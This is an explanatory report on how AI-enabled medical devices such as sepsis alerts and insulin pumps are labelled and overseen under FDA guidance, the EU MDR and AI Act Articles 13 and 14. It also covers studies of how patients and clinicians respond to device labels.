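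The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that labelling explain what the AI does, what data it takes in and what it produces. The labelling should also describe the development and test data, the device's performance and its known limitations. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers, but they have good reason to follow it because the agency decides whether to authorise their devices.

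Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software can avoid being regulated as a device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this law in January 2026.

Requiring that clinicians be able to review the reasons for an alert is a weak safeguard if they don't review them. TREWS users rarely had time to explore the factors behind an alert, and in Jabbour's experiment explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. The FDA has recognised part of the problem, reasoning that a clinician making a time-critical decision may have no chance to review the reasons.

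### What the AI Act requires of instructions

In the European Union, AI devices must meet the MDR and will also have to meet the AI Act. The Act treats an AI device as high-risk if the MDR requires an outside body to assess it. According to Shojaei and colleagues, this covers devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, but not most devices in the lowest class.

Article 13 covers instructions for use. Its main requirement, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, is that they contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that users can understand. A manufacturer may find it hard to be both concise and complete. The instructions must include the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the input data the system needs and the arrangements for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must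 also include performance for particular groups of people.

The instructions are for "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, such as hospitals. Someone wearing an insulin pump at home is not a deployer and depends instead on the MDR, which has separate requirements for devices used by laypeople. Where appropriate, the device must give them a way to verify that it will work as intended, and warn them if it has failed to produce a valid result. A built-in test of the alarm speaker would fit that requirement well.

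Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that hospitals will have to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign its oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would break this rule if it used a sepsis model on children when the instructions limit it to adults. An instruction only to exercise caution in unusual cases gives the hospital nothing definite to follow.

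### Oversight, override and stopping

*Article 14* (European Commission) requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control.

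The article therefore covers both meanings of "override", disregarding an output (dismissing a sepsis alert) and interrupting the system (switching off automated insulin delivery). When someone stops the system, it must halt "in a safe state", which is easy to define for a sepsis score but not for an insulin pump. A wearer with low glucose may need the pump to stop all insulin. But a person with type 1 diabetes could become dangerously ill if it stayed off for hours, so at other times returning to a pre-programmed rate may be safer. The stop control should make clear which of these will happen.

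There is no settled test for whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak thing to test for. The physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a course on AI, and planted errors still lowered their scores.

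Shojaei and colleagues describe two readings of the oversight requirement. It could mean verifying each output, such as confirming every lesion the software marks, or checking that the system as a whole works properly. Software meant to reduce the number of scans needing review would save no time if an expert still had to review every scan. They warn that relying mainly on clinicians' vigilance may be unsustainable, because attention declines under pressure and with routine use. They suggest matching the level of oversight to how independently the system acts and sending uncertain cases to a person.

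### Which duties apply, and when

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeping the wording of Articles 13 and 14 but delaying their application to medical devices. The high-risk requirements would originally have applied to these devices from 2 August 2027, according to Springflod's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. The new date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Some published advice is now out of date, including the August 2026 deadline in Dennstädt's guidance for hospitals.

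Older devices may be exempt from the requirements for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. In 2030, a private hospital could therefore still be using an alert that has never had to meet Articles 13 and 14.

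The requirements could also become narrower before they take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to adopt further rules by 2 August 2027 that identify where it can limit parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14. It can limit them only where product law such as the MDR gives equal or better protection. That seems easier to show for instructions, which the MDR already covers in detail, than for oversight. Shojaei and colleagues found no specific human oversight requirement in the MDR, only a call for safety mechanisms that could imply an override.

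| Rule or document | What it asks for | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American labelling rules | Adequate directions, or the equivalent information for clinicians | Binding |
| Cures Act condition on decision support | Clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation | Binding for software that claims the exemption |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Data, performance and limitations in the labelling | Recommendation, published as a draft in January 2025 |
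| MDR | Order of risk controls, instructions for use, safeguards for laypeople | Binding |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions for deployers and effective human oversight | Law, but applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| Commission rules limiting the AI Act's requirements | Less duplication with product law | Due by 2 August 2027 |

Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the device rules the main framework for AI devices. The proposal is not binding, so manufacturers still have to prepare for both sets of rules.

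The July amendments also softened the duty on training. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. This duty already applies to hospitals, although the stricter requirement for competent overseers comes later.

### What manufacturers disclose

To judge an AI device before buying it, buyers need to know whom the manufacturer tested it on, how it performed at the threshold it will use, and when it fails. The public record often omits this information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices and found that nearly half did not give the study design, more than half did not give the training sample size, and about 95% had no demographic information.

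European buyers have similar trouble. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 AI radiology products sold in Europe. The typical product provided less than a third of the information sought, and the main gaps included training data and limitations on use.

Both audits used public documents, and a manufacturer may tell its customers more in the full instructions. But a hospital that can't read those instructions until it buys the device learns about the device's limitations too late to choose another one. Patients and outside researchers may never see the instructions.

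Even a published sensitivity may be of little use without the threshold and the definition of the condition. With Epic's second sepsis model, hospitals needed very different score thresholds to catch the same share of cases, so a single recommended threshold on the label would have misled some of them.

### A label entry that a nurse could use

A manufacturer can turn sensitivity and PPV into numbers of patients. Let *N* be the number of people in every 100 who have the condition:

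True alerts = *N* × sensitivity

False alerts = true alerts × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Suppose 5 in 100 ward patients develop sepsis, and the alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 25%. It will find 4 of the 5. Those 4 make up a quarter of all alerts, so there will be 12 false ones. An invented label for this device might read:

> This sepsis alert is for adult wards and is set at a threshold of 6. Of every 100 patients, about 5 will develop sepsis. The device will send an alert for about 16, of whom 4 will have sepsis and 12 will not. It will miss about 1 patient with sepsis, so if you suspect sepsis, act even without an alert. We tested the device on 6,000 adults in three hospitals, but not on pregnant patients or people on dialysis. It gives no score until the patient has a blood count. After an alert, examine the patient before deciding on antibiotics.

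If the software can send several alerts for one patient, the label should also give the expected number of interruptions per shift.

The numbers would also change with each ward's sepsis rate. The manufacturer could provide a calculator for each hospital to enter its own rate, or the hospital could replace the estimates with its own results after a few months.

A label should not make the results of a small test look more certain than they are. If an alert caught 40 of the 50 sepsis patients in a test, its sensitivity was 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The label could then give the number of missed patients as "1 or 2 in every 5".

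### Which facts change patients' minds

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested labels on 340 American patients. Participants imagined that a doctor had recommended a smartwatch and app that use AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. They each saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight facts, so the researchers could estimate how much each fact changed the probability that a participant would choose a device.

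| Change to the label | Increase in trust, percentage points | Increase in willingness to use, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adds regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Gives high instead of low performance | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Adds oversight by a clinician | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Adds the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in instead of opt-out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Adds endorsement by experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
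| Gives external instead of internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety audits are proactive instead of reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If a device with the low performance figure had a 43% chance of being chosen, the high figure would raise that to about 58%. Many people would therefore still choose the less accurate device if its label appealed to them in other ways.

The ranking reflects partly what patients value and partly how Zhu's team set up the comparisons. They tested approval, oversight, added value and endorsement by comparing a statement with no statement, but tested performance by comparing a good figure with a worse one. A wider gap between those two figures would probably have had a larger effect.

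Some facts that matter a great deal for safety had little influence on participants' choices. External validation, which means testing the model on patients from outside the group used to develop it, can reveal that the model works badly elsewhere, yet it had only a small effect. The type of safety audit had no clear effect. Participants may not have cared about these facts, or they may not have seen how the facts would affect them. A line such as "tested at four hospitals that did not help build it" might work better than the technical term, but that would also need testing.

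Clinician oversight had the largest effect on willingness to use the device (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 20.8 points). A manufacturer could exploit this by promising a review that busy clinicians rush or skip. An honest label would specify who reviews the result, how soon, and what happens to an alert at night.

The same information affected some groups more than others. A high performance figure raised willingness to use the device by about 21 points among people with high reading health literacy, but by only 8 among those with low. Information on oversight raised it by 30 points among people aged 55 or over and by about 13 among younger groups. A label that relies on percentages may therefore be least useful to people who find health information difficult.

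In a second experiment, each participant rated four labels one at a time. In about 84% of ratings, participants agreed that the label was easy to understand, but in 27% they agreed that reading it was too mentally demanding. In 71% they said they would trust the device's results, and in 63% they said they would seek a second opinion. Some participants would therefore do both, which is encouraging because the device can be wrong.

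Nobody in the study used the watch or received an alert. The participants came from a registry of research volunteers, and 78% of those who reported their education level had at least a bachelor's degree. The results show what such people would choose in a hypothetical situation, which may differ from what they would do with a device that a doctor had already ordered.

### Three formats, one model

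Clinicians want different information. Mingels and colleagues showed clinicians and AI experts three descriptions of the same prediction model. The first was a Model Card, a one- or two-page format that Google introduced mainly for developers. The second was Model Facts, a summary for clinicians based on the boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks. The third followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in academic papers.

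Participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But Model Facts left out the size of the training data, which patients the developers had included or excluded, and how evenly the data covered different types of patient. TRIPOD-AI included these details, but some participants found its presentation too technical. One clinician would use TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts "purely" for how to apply the model in the clinic. The participants as a group recommended combining the formats.

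The clinicians also wanted performance figures that related to a decision. AUROC combines results across all possible thresholds, and one clinician pointed out that a model with a good AUROC of 0.88 could still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for a particular question. Another could work out what the measures meant each time but could not tell whether a result was good. Counts of true and false alerts at the threshold in use would address both complaints.

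The comparison cannot show which format works best. Everyone saw the three formats in the same order, and the researchers deliberately presented one as bullet points, one as prose and one as a table. A participant who preferred Model Facts may have liked its layout more than its contents. All eight clinicians worked in academic or specialist centres, where people are probably more used to reading research papers.

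### Do labels change decisions?

Neither study measured whether a label helps anyone respond correctly to an alert. Participants in Zhu's study made hypothetical choices, and those in Mingels's gave opinions on documents. Mingels and colleagues also note that Model Facts has not yet been thoroughly tested. Higher trust is poor evidence that a label helps, because a label that makes people trust a bad device more makes them less safe.

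Two experiments suggest that information can improve decisions when people see it as they decide. In Botzer's experiment, predictive values helped students choose alert thresholds. In the other, physicians did better with ChatGPT's advice when they saw its general accuracy and a rating for each case. A label could supply only the general accuracy.

To test directly whether a label helps, researchers could randomly assign wards to get either the ordinary instructions or a short label on the alert itself. They would then compare how often staff acted on true alerts and dismissed false ones. If staff with the label acted less often on both true and false alerts, the label would only have made them more sceptical.

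### Labels for people with no time

The clinicians in Mingels's study wanted information to be available inside the software at all times. Many also said they or their colleagues would not have time to read about a model, so participants favoured a short summary first, with details on demand.

Layering information saves time, but most users may never get past the first layer. Few of the trainee doctors who knew about the sepsis alert had opened the "advisor" linked to it. Anything that should change what a nurse does next has to be on the alert itself, for example "about 1 in 4 of these alerts is true" or "not tested on dialysis patients". The dialysis warning should appear only when the patient is on dialysis. But if the software can recognise those patients, the manufacturer should consider whether the software should score them at all.

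The more detailed layers of a label are for readers other than nurses, who don't need to read ten pages between patients. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy a device can spend an afternoon studying the training data and the results for different groups. The team that sets the threshold needs to know how the device performs at several settings, and a trainer needs to know its known failures.

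Wearers have more time to learn about a device, but not while responding to an alarm that has just woken them. Participants in the study by Robinson and colleagues asked for pamphlets, online videos, in-person training and practice devices. A practice device could be especially useful for alarms and manual overrides, because new wearers could hear the urgent low alarm and find the stop control before they need either.

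Unlike printed labels, in-software labels can also be updated when the device changes. If a hospital raises its alert threshold or installs a new version of the model, the number of true and false alerts changes, and the printed manual becomes out of date. The software can show the current version and threshold, along with the results for that combination if someone has measured them.
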